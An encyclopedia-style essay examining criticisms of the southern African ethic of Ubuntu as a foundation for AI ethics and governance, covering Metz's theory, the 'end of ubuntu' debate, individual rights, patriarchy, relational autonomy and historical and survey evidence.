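# Criticisms of Ubuntu as a foundation for AI ethics and governance

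## What Ubuntu is and why it was proposed for AI

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic which holds that people become fully persons through good relations with others. It belongs to Afro-communitarianism, a family of African moral and political theories that give community a basic role in personhood and duty. Since about 2020, several scholars have proposed Ubuntu as a foundation for the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), or at least as a corrective to the principles that companies, governments and international bodies already use. Other scholars, some of them African philosophers, doubt that it is suited to this role. They draw some of their arguments from an older dispute over whether Ubuntu could serve as a public morality for South Africa after apartheid.

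### The word and the saying

The word *ubuntu* comes from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu, Xhosa and Ndebele, and literally means humanness. Sotho-Tswana speakers say *botho* and Shona speakers say *hunhu*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* lists related words for a person across the Bantu language family, from *umuntu* in Zulu to *omundu* among the Herero of Namibia. Most explanations of the ethic start from the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons".

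The philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, argues that Nguni speakers mean much more by this saying than that people need one another, which is how it sounds in English. They use "person" as a term of value, so someone can be more or less of a person, and it is better to be more of one. Archbishop Desmond Tutu explained that saying someone "has ubuntu" is high praise. People may say that someone who treats others with hostility or indifference is not a person at all. The first half of the saying is therefore a call to become a person in the full sense, and the second half gives the means, which is communal relationship with others.

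Personhood, in this literature, is therefore a moral standing that a human being achieves by living well with others, and can fall short of or lose. This differs from the legal or philosophical sense of the word, in which every adult human is equally a person from the start. Much of the argument over Ubuntu and individual rights depends on this difference.

### A way of life, a slogan and a theory

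People use "Ubuntu" for three different things, and an objection to one of them may leave the others untouched.

Ubuntu can mean the customs and attitudes of particular southern African communities, past or present. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Korekore-Nyombwe people of northern Zimbabwe, who would offer a stranger water before the stranger asked for directions or a bed. Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, mentions *letsema*, in which neighbours moved from field to field to bring in one another's harvest, and *lekgotla*, in which a community or its elders talked until they reached consensus. Whether people lived like this, and how many still do, is a question for historians and social scientists.

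Ubuntu can also be a political slogan. Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in the 1990s, credited Ubuntu with leading victims of apartheid to forgive instead of demanding retribution. In 2005 President Thabo Mbeki called for promoting Ubuntu as a value system that should define South Africans' identity. The encyclopedia entry describes two agreements in Zimbabwe as expressions of the same spirit: the 1987 accord between the country's two main parties, which followed violence that killed about 20,000 people, and the power-sharing deal of 2008. The philosopher Michael Onyebuchi Eze wrote more critically that the South African commission used Ubuntu as an ideology for political ends. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi were thinking partly of such political appeals when they announced "the end of ubuntu" in 2013.

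Finally, Ubuntu can be a moral theory, a general principle that philosophers state and defend about what makes actions right or wrong. Metz's version is the most widely known. He says that he is not describing the beliefs of any African people, and that perhaps nobody held his exact principle before he wrote it down. He builds his theory from ideas that recur in southern African thought, much as modern South African lawyers still speak of "Roman Dutch law" without reproducing all of the original.

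Evidence that pre-colonial villages were quarrelsome would weaken a claim about Ubuntu as a way of life, and evidence that politicians invoke Ubuntu to silence opponents would discredit it as a slogan, but neither would show that Metz's principle is false. A successful defence of the principle also would not show that Africans live by it or want machines to follow it.

### Metz's principle of right and wrong

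In Metz's theory, right actions honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care for one another's quality of life. An action is wrong exactly to the extent that it fails to respect friendship or the capacity for it. Metz gives the everyday words in this principle fairly exact meanings.

For Metz, "friendship" combines two relationships, identity and solidarity. Identity is sharing a way of life. People who identify with each other think of themselves as a "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and co-ordinate their behaviour in joint projects. Solidarity is caring for others' quality of life, which means doing what one can reasonably expect to benefit them, for their own sake and usually out of sympathy. A fully communal relationship needs both, but one can exist without the other. Metz suggests that workers and managers in a capitalist firm probably identify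 with one another but feel little solidarity, while an anonymous donor shows solidarity without identity.

Metz argues that people should "respect", or "honour", friendship rather than produce as much of it as possible. To honour friendship is, roughly, to be as friendly as one can and to foster friendliness in others without using very unfriendly means. Metz rejects a rule to maximise friendship because it would permit a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save three others if this led to more friendly relationships in the long run.

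Metz holds that human beings have dignity because they are capable of friendship, or of relating to others communally, whether or not they use that ability well. Everyone above a certain threshold of ability has equal dignity. One strand of southern African thought holds instead that dignity grows with the degree of personhood someone has achieved, so that elders and ancestors have the most. Metz objects that such a view cannot support equal human rights. He adds that it would imply that a peaceful prisoner in solitary confinement, cut off from all community, has no dignity for the confinement to violate. He accepts that a very small number of human beings lack the ability altogether, but holds that they probably have moral status on other grounds.

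The theory permits very unfriendly treatment of a person when it is necessary to prevent or correct that person's own comparable unfriendliness, so it is not pacifist. Metz compares kidnapping with quarantine. Both may involve locking someone in a room, but the kidnapper's victim has done nothing to warrant it, whereas a carrier of a deadly disease who refuses to isolate is endangering others.

Metz's theory reaches many of the same verdicts as other moral theories but explains them differently. Deception, coercion and exploitation are usually wrong for a utilitarian because of the harm they do, and for a follower of Kant because they violate the victim's autonomy. On Metz's theory, they are wrong because the deceiver or exploiter distances himself from the other person, subordinates her, or is indifferent to her good. Metz developed this account to ground South Africa's Bill of Rights and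 to answer complaints that Ubuntu was vague, collectivist and out of date. He did not write it for AI, though writers on AI have since drawn on it.

### The complaint about AI ethics

Writers who propose Ubuntu for AI start from the complaint that AI ethics is currently Western. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, cite a survey of published guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues. The survey found that the guidelines converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what these terms meant and how to put them into practice. Most of the guidelines came from economically developed, mostly Western countries. African states had no independent part in writing them, beyond any voice they had through international organisations. *The ethics at the intersection of artificial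 intelligence and transhumanism* argues that Western theories such as consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics also dominate the field, and that its scholars largely ignore African perspectives.

The case for using Ubuntu in AI ethics combines two complaints. Critics say that existing guidelines treat the individual as the basic unit, so that respect for autonomy means leaving a single person free to decide, and privacy means that person's control over their own data. Scholars also call the neglect of African thought an epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers, for example by discounting ideas because of who holds them. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other, because a fully representative committee might still write individualist rules, and a committee with no African members might write good rules without remedying the neglect of African thought.

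Gwagwa and colleagues also point out that computer hardware uses Congolese cobalt and algorithms are trained on African data, yet Africans have little say over the technology and may see little of the wealth it creates. They see the omission of African ideas from AI ethics as part of a longer history in which outsiders took Africa's resources and imposed their own values on the continent.

### What the proposals would change

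Sabelo Mhlambi made one of the earliest and most cited proposals. In a 2019 talk to a library congress, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019), he called Ubuntu "pan-African" and used it to argue that standards are needed to protect social harmony as machines take over human tasks. According to the abstract of his 2020 paper, reprinted in the Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, AI developed out of a Western view that to be a person is to be rational. Mhlambi argues that this view has always excluded people, with colonisers and Enlightenment thinkers denying full personhood to those they judged less rational, by race and by sex. He also argues that the same hierarchies shape the data and purposes of AI systems, and that the apparent rationality of machines hides how uncritically they copy discriminatory patterns.

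Mhlambi wants to replace rationality with relationality. In *Research summary*, a digest of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wright (2020) explains that one keeps personhood by serving the community and loses it by harming any of three interdependent goods: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Predictive policing does such harm because it reduces people to data points and treats them apart from their communities. Mhlambi also criticises surveillance capitalism, the practice of observing behaviour in order to predict and manipulate it, and data coloniality, the extraction of data along colonial lines. On Wright's reading, even a machine could hold or lose personhood depending on its service to the community, whereas Metz holds that dignity rests on a capacity to love. Mhlambi told an interviewer that building AI by seeking fairness and consensus will be slow, "but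 that's fine" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, also calls for a shift from the rational to the relational, but gives Ubuntu a smaller part than later citations might suggest. Ubuntu is one of several sources for her relational ethics, a term for any ethics that starts from relationships rather than separate individuals. The others include Black feminist thought, complexity science and enactive cognitive science, which treats knowing as something people do by engaging with the world and each other. Birhane mentions Ubuntu briefly, through the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti's phrase "I am because we are", but bases her detailed exposition and the tenets that follow on Black feminism and enactivism.

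Birhane wants to change how data scientists think about harm. She argues that they should begin with the people a system hurts most, and ask who benefits from it before asking how to make its data more representative. For example, pedestrian-detection software makes more errors with dark-skinned people. A larger dataset might shrink that gap, but Birhane wants the software's makers to ask first what it is for and whether it should exist. She also asks data scientists to treat bias as a product of history that no technical fix can permanently remove, to value understanding above prediction, and to recognise that sorting people into categories changes their lives. She says that she is offering criticism and not a list of solutions, so it would be unfair to fault her paper for not supplying rules. It would also be a mistake to cite the paper as proof that Ubuntu can supply them.

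Gwagwa and colleagues have the more practical aim of keeping the international principles and using Ubuntu to guide how people apply them, especially in places the drafters did not have in mind. Autonomy, their clearest case, may clash with communal decision-making if it is read as the uncoerced choice of a lone individual. They find common ground in relational autonomy, the view that social relations form and sustain a person's capacity for self-direction. On this view, a community can help its members choose and pursue their own plans. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) propose rewriting the autonomy principle in similarly relational terms because, they argue, the current version misses harms tied to the legacy of colonisation.

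The proposals differ in emphasis on privacy. According to Wright, Mhlambi condemns surveillance because it destroys privacy and with it human dignity. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) reports that other advocates use Ubuntu to question privacy as a personal right. They argue that data about one person also affects others, so individual consent cannot settle how a company may use it. The two positions are compatible, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do when a community wants to share data and one of its members does not.

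### Representing Africa, or improving on everyone's ethics

These proposals put Ubuntu forward for two purposes, to represent African views in a debate that has left them out and to offer a better ethic for everyone, inside and outside Africa. Gwagwa and colleagues pursue both. They say that drawing on a value from the world's most disadvantaged region would bring "practical and symbolic" benefits for inclusion, while conceding that a relational approach is not unique to Africa. They also describe Ubuntu as something that Africa can export. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is concerned mainly with the second purpose, and recommends a relational outlook for specifying, developing and analysing AI systems in general.

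More recent work tries to show what Ubuntu would add in practice. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on clinical AI in Africa, imagines a system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends an evidence-based treatment, but ignores the patient's family obligations, religious commitments and ability to keep to the treatment. According to Ubuntu, the recommendation could be accurate but still inadequate, because it does nothing for the relationships that care depends on. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) uses Ubuntu to develop design principles for trust in AI, and judges earlier treatments of the subject in the AI literature to be somewhat superficial.

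To represent Africa, Ubuntu must be a view that Africans actually hold, and how widely they share it is disputed. If it is proposed instead as a better ethic for everyone, it needs good arguments, and its place of origin matters no more than Kant's does. Metz's theory is a candidate for a universal ethic, but it is poorly suited to represent Africa because he does not claim that anyone held his principle before him. Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, sees a risk of tokenism when writers invoke Ubuntu mainly to give AI ethics African legitimacy, and wants them to use it to challenge inequality and shift power.

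Critics of the proposal make five main charges: that Ubuntu is vague, that its advocates romanticise the African past, that it is hard on dissenters, that scholars wrongly present it as the ethic of all of Africa, and that lawmakers and engineers would struggle to turn it into enforceable rules.

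## Philosophical arguments: is Ubuntu obsolete, romanticised or hard on individuals?

The argument that Ubuntu belongs to a vanished way of life predates the proposal to use it for AI. In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) urged South Africans to give it up as a guide to public life, and other philosophers have been responding ever since. The dispute is about South Africa after apartheid, not AI, but if Ubuntu cannot guide life in a modern city, it probably cannot guide the technology people use there either.

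### The case for ending Ubuntu

Matolino and Kwindingwi begin with an assault filmed by security cameras in central Bloemfontein. A taxi driver reversed onto the pavement and knocked down a pedestrian, then got out and kicked him in the abdomen as he struggled to stand. A woman got out of the taxi, probably to help, but the driver shoved her back in and drove off. The men standing nearby did nothing. The Minister of Police went on television to lament the lack of ubuntu, and Matolino and Kwindingwi ask whether the minister had any reason to expect ubuntu there. Molefe and Muade (2024), who defend the ethic, quote both the passage and the question in *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*.

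In *Reflections on Bernard Matolino’s Contribution to Philosophy in Africa*, Molefe (2022) takes the point to be that politicians appeal to Ubuntu when they have no plan. He recalls that President Mbeki's economic policy brought growth and some jobs but did not redistribute wealth, and that Mbeki then asked the newly rich to show Ubuntu by sharing.

Matolino and Kwindingwi complain that people expect far too much of the word "Ubuntu". South Africans have taken it to be the authentic African ethic, a way of life, an ideal for individuals, the proper public spirit and even a definition of life. The government chose *Batho Pele*, "people first", as its slogan for public services partly in homage to Ubuntu. The two philosophers attribute this enthusiasm to the new black elite, which wanted to restore the dignity of the black majority and forge a black identity.

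Matolino and Kwindingwi call the political story behind the revival of Ubuntu a narrative of return, in which Africans lived in harmony until Europeans conquered them, and independence now allows them to live as authentic Africans again. They object that African governments further north acted on similar stories with disastrous results. The usual example is *ujamaa*, the African socialism that Julius Nyerere introduced in Tanzania. They also object that whoever promotes such a story closes off other ways of being African and favours a pre-modern life without showing that it was better.

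Molefe explains the charge of romanticism as the complaint that a philosopher imagines a peaceful and prosperous Africa, credits its success to some African value, and expects the same value to produce peace and prosperity today. This charge overlaps with that of essentialism, which means treating one set of values as the shared and fixed moral character of all Africans.

The argument that Ubuntu is obsolete does not depend on these political points. In passages that Metz quotes, Matolino and Kwindingwi say that Ubuntu needs "undifferentiated, small and tight-knit communities". People in such communities recognise and depend on one another, and this produces the solidarity Ubuntu requires. On this argument, industry and modern life have destroyed most of these communities for good. Ubuntu has therefore lost the setting in which people could practise it and is now only a word for elites to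 manipulate.

### Metz's reply

Metz accepts most of the political criticism. He finds it "hard to disagree" that narratives of return do harm, or that South Africans often invoke Ubuntu as part of one. But he argues that misuse does not refute an ethic, just as Social Darwinists did not refute natural selection by using it to argue against state help for the poor. He acknowledges that Matolino and Kwindingwi do not claim otherwise, and reads them as holding that Ubuntu has bad political effects and no philosophical merit to make up for them.

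Even if Ubuntu were a sound ethic, philosophers might do better not to discuss it, because their work could help politicians who misuse the word. Metz replies that if politicians ignore philosophers, philosophical work on Ubuntu does no harm, and if they pay attention, philosophers can use their influence to criticise the misuse and reclaim the word. This is persuasive about philosophy journals, but less so about AI policy. Scholars who recommend Ubuntu to governments and international bodies are addressing the people most likely to turn it into a slogan, and officials may adopt the word and leave out the criticism.

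On obsolescence, Metz thinks a sound moral theory would be true everywhere, regardless of who devised it or believes it, just as water is H₂O everywhere even though Western scientists discovered this. He does not think Matolino and Kwindingwi disagree, since they would then have needed to survey people's beliefs rather than write a philosophical article. Their better argument is that nobody in a modern city can behave as Ubuntu requires. But they list its core values as humaneness, caring, sharing, respect and compassion, and people in Johannesburg can show all of these.

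The close relationships of village life are harder to reproduce. But Metz points out that hospitality to strangers was also central to Ubuntu, and that this hospitality cannot depend on everyone knowing one another.

Metz also defends bureaucracy. A clerk who treats applicants as numbers and holds them to fixed rules is not sharing a way of life with them, so the encounter lacks some Ubuntu. But if clerks decided cases according to how well they got on with each applicant, the state would not be treating its residents as equals. Fixed procedures also allow the state to serve many more people. Metz concludes that it should give up some closeness to its clients to do much more for their quality of life. The same reasoning could justify an automated benefits system that is consistent and fast. Anyone who uses Ubuntu to condemn impersonal algorithms therefore has to explain why Metz's defence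 applies to the clerk but not to the software.

Metz thinks modern societies could also revive more of what villages did. A government might ask builders to put up school libraries, wealthier households to give books and retired people to run them, then publicise who contributed. Planners could arrange a dozen homes around a shared play area. South Africa's ruling party could appoint more ministers from outside its own ranks, in the spirit of consensus. With such changes in mind, Metz says Ubuntu is now well placed to leave behind undesirable ways of life associated with it, "such as sexism and conservatism". He thus admits that the tradition needs correcting, and would use his own principle of friendship to correct it.

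### The exchange since 2014

Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, held that Metz had not weakened the original position, and called Metz's defence dogmatic rather than philosophical. Chimakonam (2016), in *The end of ubuntu or its beginning in Matolino-Kwindingwi-Metz debate*, thought neither side had won. He agreed with Metz that the arguments for ending Ubuntu were not decisive, and with Matolino that Metz's system might be less secure than Metz supposed. He wanted philosophers to re-invent Ubuntu rather than restore it.

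Koenane and Olatunji (2017), in *Is it the end or just the beginning of ubuntu?*, sided with Metz and denied that Ubuntu, as a moral theory, is a narrative of return. They also rejected what they took to be Metz's allegation that the 2013 article argued *ad hominem*, although Metz had said plainly that the article does not reject the philosophy merely because people misuse it. Adeate (2022), in *The end of ubuntu*, which reuses the 2013 article's title, treats the declaration of ubuntu's end as part of Matolino's wider scepticism about Afro-communitarianism. In Adeate's view, the declaration should prompt defenders to match their claims to how these ideals work in reality.

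Matolino has since answered the objection that people's bad behaviour cannot refute Ubuntu because it is a theory. *What Ubuntu Cannot Do for South Africa and Zimbabwe* (Matolino, 2023) argues that Ubuntu's theorists take their material from the sayings and customs of real societies, so they cannot ignore those societies once they change. It contrasts the proverbs that theorists quote with the speech of Zimbabwean streets since the economy collapsed, where new Shona expressions praise individual cunning. *Ubuntu and Violence* (Matolino, 2025) adds that a principle can lose its appeal when circumstances change. Harmony is a reasonable aim in a settled village, but in a violent and broken state most people aim first to survive. If defenders reply that Ubuntu adapts, Matolino asks them to show how adapting affects its core values.

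The argument from origins does little to weaken Metz's position, because he draws on southern African ideas but gives independent reasons for his principle. It is more effective against anyone who offers a proverb as proof that Ubuntu is a living African ethic. The argument about survival is harder for Metz to answer, because his modern examples all need a working government and citizens willing to trust it. Matolino cites the philosopher Leonhard Praeg, who considers Metz's picture of a modern Ubuntu society utopian in a country as violent as South Africa.

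Molefe and Muade reject the premise that the values of Ubuntu depended on small societies, because Great Zimbabwe and the Zulu kingdom were large. These examples show that Africans built large states, but not that their subjects practised Ubuntu towards strangers. Molefe and Muade are more convincing when they argue that politicians should change social conditions that stop people from becoming humane. Molefe similarly suggests that Cold War rivalry and foreign debt may have helped to ruin *ujamaa*. If so, its failure is weak evidence that Ubuntu would fail too.

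Molefe and Muade also think it unphilosophical to call for the end of any moral theory, since even the harshest critics of utilitarianism have not done so. They recognise, however, that Matolino and Kwindingwi may only want to stop Ubuntu from being the central basis of politics, which would leave scholars free to teach and debate it. The legal philosopher Cees Maris complained that the 2013 article offered no replacement for Ubuntu, and he proposed political liberalism, according to *Does Chimakonam stand up for Metz’s defence of ubuntu*, a reply to him. Matolino has now suggested his own alternative in *Beyond ubuntu and decoloniality*, which argues that precarity describes modern African life, and especially migration, better than Ubuntu does. But precarity is a condition, and a legislator would still need to know what people owe to those who live in it.

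These replies refute the strict claim that nobody can practise Ubuntu outside a small village. But Ubuntu's defenders have answered that claim partly by making Ubuntu less distinctive. Molefe and Muade call kindness and Ubuntu's other virtues "transcultural" and know of no moral outlook that rejects them. If Ubuntu consists only of these virtues, it is not obsolete, but it adds little to AI ethics beyond an African vocabulary. Metz gives a better answer when he argues that no other influential modern theory explains wrongness in general as a failure of friendliness. That makes his version distinctive, but also more open to dispute.

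### Does the community come before the individual?

Advocates of Ubuntu for AI often say that existing principles give too much weight to the individual, while critics fear that Ubuntu gives too little. African philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mainly through the work of Ifeanyi Menkiti and Kwame Gyekye.

Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, argued in a 1984 essay that African thought puts the community before the individual. In his view, people earn personhood by carrying out duties to the community, and individual rights are secondary to those duties. Gyekye, from Ghana, considered this too radical and defended a moderate communitarianism. He agreed that communities shape people from birth, but held that people are also naturally able to judge and choose, so they can question their community's values and reject some. He gave the individual and the community equal moral standing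 and allowed for individual rights.

Molefe reports Matolino's objection, first published in 2009, that the two positions do not really differ because neither takes rights seriously. Gyekye gives some grounds for this objection by allowing the community to override a right when its important values are at stake. That alone does not show that he fails to take rights seriously, since every legal system limits rights. Much depends on who decides that a communal interest is important enough, and on whether the individual can appeal to anyone outside the community.

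Matolino's list of Ubuntu's fundamentals begins with the rule that no individual's claims can trump the sanctity of the community. Molefe and Muade interpret the ethic very differently, distinguishing *umuntu*, a human being, from *ubuntu*, the excellence of character that a human being should acquire. On their view, someone who never acquires it still has full human dignity, which makes some ways of treating people wrong however much society would gain. Metz's account of dignity also protects such people.

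Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions whether Metz can ground human rights in a single value. The right to be left alone is an obvious difficulty. A hermit may want no communal relationships, and Metz, who values people for their capacity to have them, needs to explain why the hermit's neighbours should respect his wish. Metz can say that forcing company on the hermit would be unfriendly, but this protects him for the sake of relationships he does not want.

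Molefe thinks this debate has distracted African philosophers from the domination of Africa by other parts of the world. His point has some force for AI, because a foreign company that exploits the data of an African town may wrong the town as a whole in a way that individual rights may not capture. But protecting the town from the company does not protect its residents from one another.

### The charge of patriarchy

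Molefe and Muade concede that it would make sense to call for the end of Ubuntu if it had moral and political consequences that degraded some people, such as xenophobia, racism or tribalism. Sexism would count too, and feminist critics have raised it in the debate over AI. According to the University of Cape Town, a 2025 article by Mensah and van Wynsberghe examines Ubuntu and "sustainable AI" from an African feminist standpoint. They warn that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu may reproduce the marginalisation it should remedy. They want Ubuntu to confront the hierarchies within African traditions, but do not call for abandoning it.

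The idea that people achieve personhood makes the danger easier to see. Suppose a community judges people by how well they perform their roles, and expects women to defer to husbands and elders. A woman who refuses may then seem to be failing as a person, when she has a legitimate grievance. Deciding by consensus will not help her if only senior men take part.

Metz can reply that subordinating someone is unfriendly, so a patriarchal custom violates the principle behind Ubuntu. This reply works well against cruelty, but less well against kindly hierarchy. A husband may care deeply for his wife, and she may take pride in the family, while he makes every important decision. To condemn this marriage, Metz has to insist that people truly share a way of life only if they decide together. This requirement is reasonable, but it adds an ideal of equality that the saying about persons does not state.

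If outsiders supply that ideal, it becomes harder to present the corrected ethic as representative of African thought. Omotoso (2025) notes that Gouws and van Zyl argue that dominant moral approaches have not addressed women's needs, but then fall back on concepts from Northern feminism. But African feminists also have their own ideas to draw on. Omotoso cites the theologian Mercy Oduyoye, whose method of interpreting culture is rooted in Sankofa, a West African philosophy. A reformed Ubuntu could use work like this, although Sankofa comes from well outside southern Africa.

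### Relational autonomy and the resident who refuses

Advocates of Ubuntu for AI can appeal to relational autonomy to answer the charges that Ubuntu suppresses individuals and subordinates women. On this view, community and autonomy need not conflict. Mhlambi and Tiribelli draw the idea from both moral philosophy and Ubuntu. Feminist philosophers developed much of the work on it in moral philosophy, partly to explain how an oppressive upbringing or marriage can damage a woman's ability to choose. Relational autonomy therefore gives people grounds to criticise a community as well as to value it.

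An invented case can test how much protection Ubuntu gives individuals. A developer asks a village of 400 people for its clinic's records to train a model that diagnoses tuberculosis, and offers the village free use of the model in return. The council, all older men, discusses the offer for a week and accepts. One resident refuses to share her record because it mentions a treatment she has hidden from her husband's family, and she doubts that removing names will protect her in such a small place.

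*The Ubuntu Way*, an article on AI in health research, says Ubuntu requires researchers to promote both participants' welfare and the community's interest. These two duties conflict in this case.

A strong communitarian who follows Menkiti would probably say that the resident's duty to help her neighbours comes first. On this view, she may ask the council for better safeguards, but she has no right that can stop it. One who prized consensus might object that the council has not reached it while she still disagrees. But if consensus requires every resident's agreement, each resident has a veto, which in this case protects her at least as well as an individual right would.

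A moderate communitarian would weigh her privacy against the benefit. Losing one record in 400 would hardly affect the model, while exposure could do her serious harm, so she should win. If 150 residents refused and the model became unreliable, the council might win instead, even though her reason for refusing would be the same.

Metz would probably also take her side. Using her record against her will does not share a way of life with her, and it shows little care for her welfare. The council also cannot compare her to the disease carrier who refuses quarantine, since she is not infecting anyone. But it could borrow Metz's defence of bureaucracy and say that it is giving up some closeness with one resident to care better for everyone's health. Metz could answer that impersonal procedures are only mildly unfriendly, whereas exposing a woman's secret is very unfriendly, and his theory rules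 out very unfriendly means. The verdict then depends on how unfriendly it is to use a record without consent, and people who accept Metz's principle might disagree about that if nobody could ever trace the record to her.

Under relational autonomy, the council would ask about matters that a consent form leaves out, such as whether she is afraid of her in-laws, whether she would speak more freely to a nurse she trusts or at a meeting of women, and whether she could withdraw her record later. The answers might improve the terms or change her mind. If she still refuses and the council accepts her refusal as autonomous, it must leave her record out, just as it would under a rule of individual consent. If the council may instead declare her refusal not truly autonomous because she has set herself against the community, relational autonomy has become a way to overrule her. Most advocates would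 surely want the council to respect her refusal. In that case, relational autonomy changes how the village should consult her, but the final decision about her record is still hers.

Some advocates prefer to treat data as a commons. The University of Cape Town describes proposals in which people govern data together, through cooperation and care, as a shared resource rather than a commodity. This could give the village more power against the developer, because residents would bargain as a group. They would still have to agree whether a member may keep her own record out of the commons, and who would hear her appeal if the council said no.

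## Interviews, surveys and history: whose values are they?

Advocates who want Ubuntu to represent Africa in AI ethics usually describe it as an old ethic that Africans share and live by. Researchers can check these claims, though few have tried. Much of the evidence comes from Christian Gade, a Danish philosopher who studied old texts and interviewed South Africans about what the word means.

### How old is the idea?

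In *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice*, Gade (2013) searched Google Books for the word "ubuntu" and recorded how authors defined it. He found 31 texts that used the word before 1950, the oldest from 1846, although other scholars had assumed that it first appeared in print after 1950. The early authors all seem to have meant a quality of human beings. Many translated it as "human nature" or "humanity", though John Colenso, the missionary bishop of Natal, also gave "good moral disposition" in 1861.

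Writers began to call ubuntu a philosophy or an ethic in the 1960s, "African humanism" in the 1970s and a worldview in the 1990s. Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange published the first book on the subject in 1980, as white rule ended in Zimbabwe. They proposed "Hunhuism or Ubuntuism" as the new state's political philosophy and used it to argue for a government of national unity and the protection of communal land. Stanlake Samkange recalled that when he told some students he was a Hunhuist, they sneered and asked what that was. He answered that intellectuals like themselves had a duty to distil their grandfathers' philosophy and set it out for the world.

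The earliest text Gade found that links ubuntu to the saying "a person is a person through other persons" dates from 1992. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, also places the now standard definition in the early 1990s. Gade suspects that the link became common after South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 called for ubuntu without defining it. He also points to the philosopher Augustine Shutte, whose book *Philosophy for Africa* explored the saying. Gade found the word "ubuntu" in only one sentence of the 1993 edition, but in a new foreword for American readers in 1995, Shutte presented ubuntu as the book's subject. Shutte later told Gade that he could not remember where he had first heard the word.

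This history undermines the claim that the saying has always defined Ubuntu, but the saying itself may be older than that link, which is all Gade dated. His evidence is also skewed, because every author he found from before the 1950s was of European descent, and such writers may have recorded a one-word translation and missed the ideas around it. Gade considers the possibility that ubuntu, in its older sense of a human quality, already implied an ethic that later authors spelled out, but he thinks calling it a philosophy was still a new claim. Southern Africans have evidently had a word for admirable humanity since at least the nineteenth century, though there is much less evidence that they had a theory of personhood under that name.

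### What South Africans told Gade

Gade also gathered the views of more than fifty South Africans of African descent, mostly between 2008 and 2010, through interviews, conversations and e-mails. These people included victims of apartheid, former members of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, Zulu traditional leaders, politicians, academics and civil servants. He added published statements by others. He wanted to find as many different answers as he could, and he says his material cannot show how common any of them is.

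Some people described ubuntu as a moral quality. Pumla Gobodo-Madikizela, who had served on one of the commission's committees, called it empathy and gave the example of stopping to greet a stranger who looks troubled. Others described it as a philosophy or worldview in which people are interconnected. Bongani Finca, a former commissioner, said that when a community breaks, its members break too. The same person might give both kinds of answer at different times.

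They disagreed more sharply about who counts as a person. Some held that every human being does. But the newspaper columnist Fred Khumalo recalled growing up in KwaZulu-Natal with the belief that whites were not *abantu*, or people. The politician Mangosuthu Buthelezi blamed this usage on apartheid officials, who had used "Bantu" to mean black people only. The philosopher Mogobe Ramose wrote that in traditional thought people become persons only after going through the community's rituals. Bhekithemba Mchunu, an adviser to traditional leaders, said that neighbours may decide that a murderer or rapist is no longer a person and, if no leader is there to calm them, may kill the offender "for the sake of protecting ubuntu".

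The interviews do not show that South Africans lack a shared ethic, since people in any country would probably disagree about how to define a concept like justice. But an advocate who appeals to what Africans believe has to count the unattractive answers too. Metz's theory rules out both the racial restriction and the killing because it gives dignity to everyone capable of friendship. He reaches that conclusion by philosophical argument, regardless of how many people in KwaZulu-Natal agree with it.

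### Forgiveness and violence

Tutu called Ubuntu the main ingredient in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's achievements. Gade disputed this in 2017. According to Yilma, Gade found that Ubuntu played no significant role in the process and that the commission did not consciously try to use it. In his thesis, Gade had already raised a similar doubt about restorative justice, which aims to repair relationships more than to punish. Writers often present the commission as a model of restorative justice, but the term appears in the transcripts of only three public hearings.

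Victims may still have forgiven out of ubuntu even if the commission did not plan its work around the idea. Attackers shot Cecilia Hlokofa's husband dead, beat her and broke her arm. She told Gade that ubuntu meant forgiving a wrongdoer who had not apologised. Two former commissioners also linked ubuntu to forgiveness. But these interviews took place about ten years after most of the hearings. By then Tutu's account was well known and may have influenced what people said.

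Yilma cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa as a further sign that the ideals of Ubuntu are less mainstream than advocates hope. In *Xenophobia and the end of ontological ubuntu*, Sule (2022) argues that xenophobia discredits Ubuntu as a uniquely African way of being, but not as a moral ideal for all human beings.

Bad conduct is weak evidence that people do not hold a norm, because people often break norms they sincerely accept. Theft is common in countries where almost everyone thinks stealing is wrong. The attackers may also be a small minority. Their neighbours' reactions would be better evidence. If most were ashamed or tried to shelter the victims, they probably accepted a duty to strangers, but if most thought that foreigners had no claim on them, the duty probably stopped at the edge of the community. Some of Gade's interviewees do draw such a boundary, but he does not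 report anyone drawing it by nationality.

### A survey of Africans who work with AI

The evidence closest to AI comes from Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*. They sent a questionnaire in English to people who had attended workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana in 2023, and to contacts in companies and institutions. After removing nine people who had not grown up in Africa, they had 157 respondents from 25 African countries, 46 of whom worked outside the continent. Nine in ten had a university degree.

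Most respondents agreed that the community they grew up in guided their values. Respondents agreed overwhelmingly that people must consider their families, neighbours and colleagues, because "no one makes it on their own in life". They were divided over whether everyone has a right to do whatever they want and should not consider how the community might judge them. Among respondents from Namibia, 55% agreed, as did 53% of those from South Africa, while 83% of Zambians and 60% of Ethiopians disagreed. Some of these national groups may have been very small, since the comparison included every country with at least five respondents.

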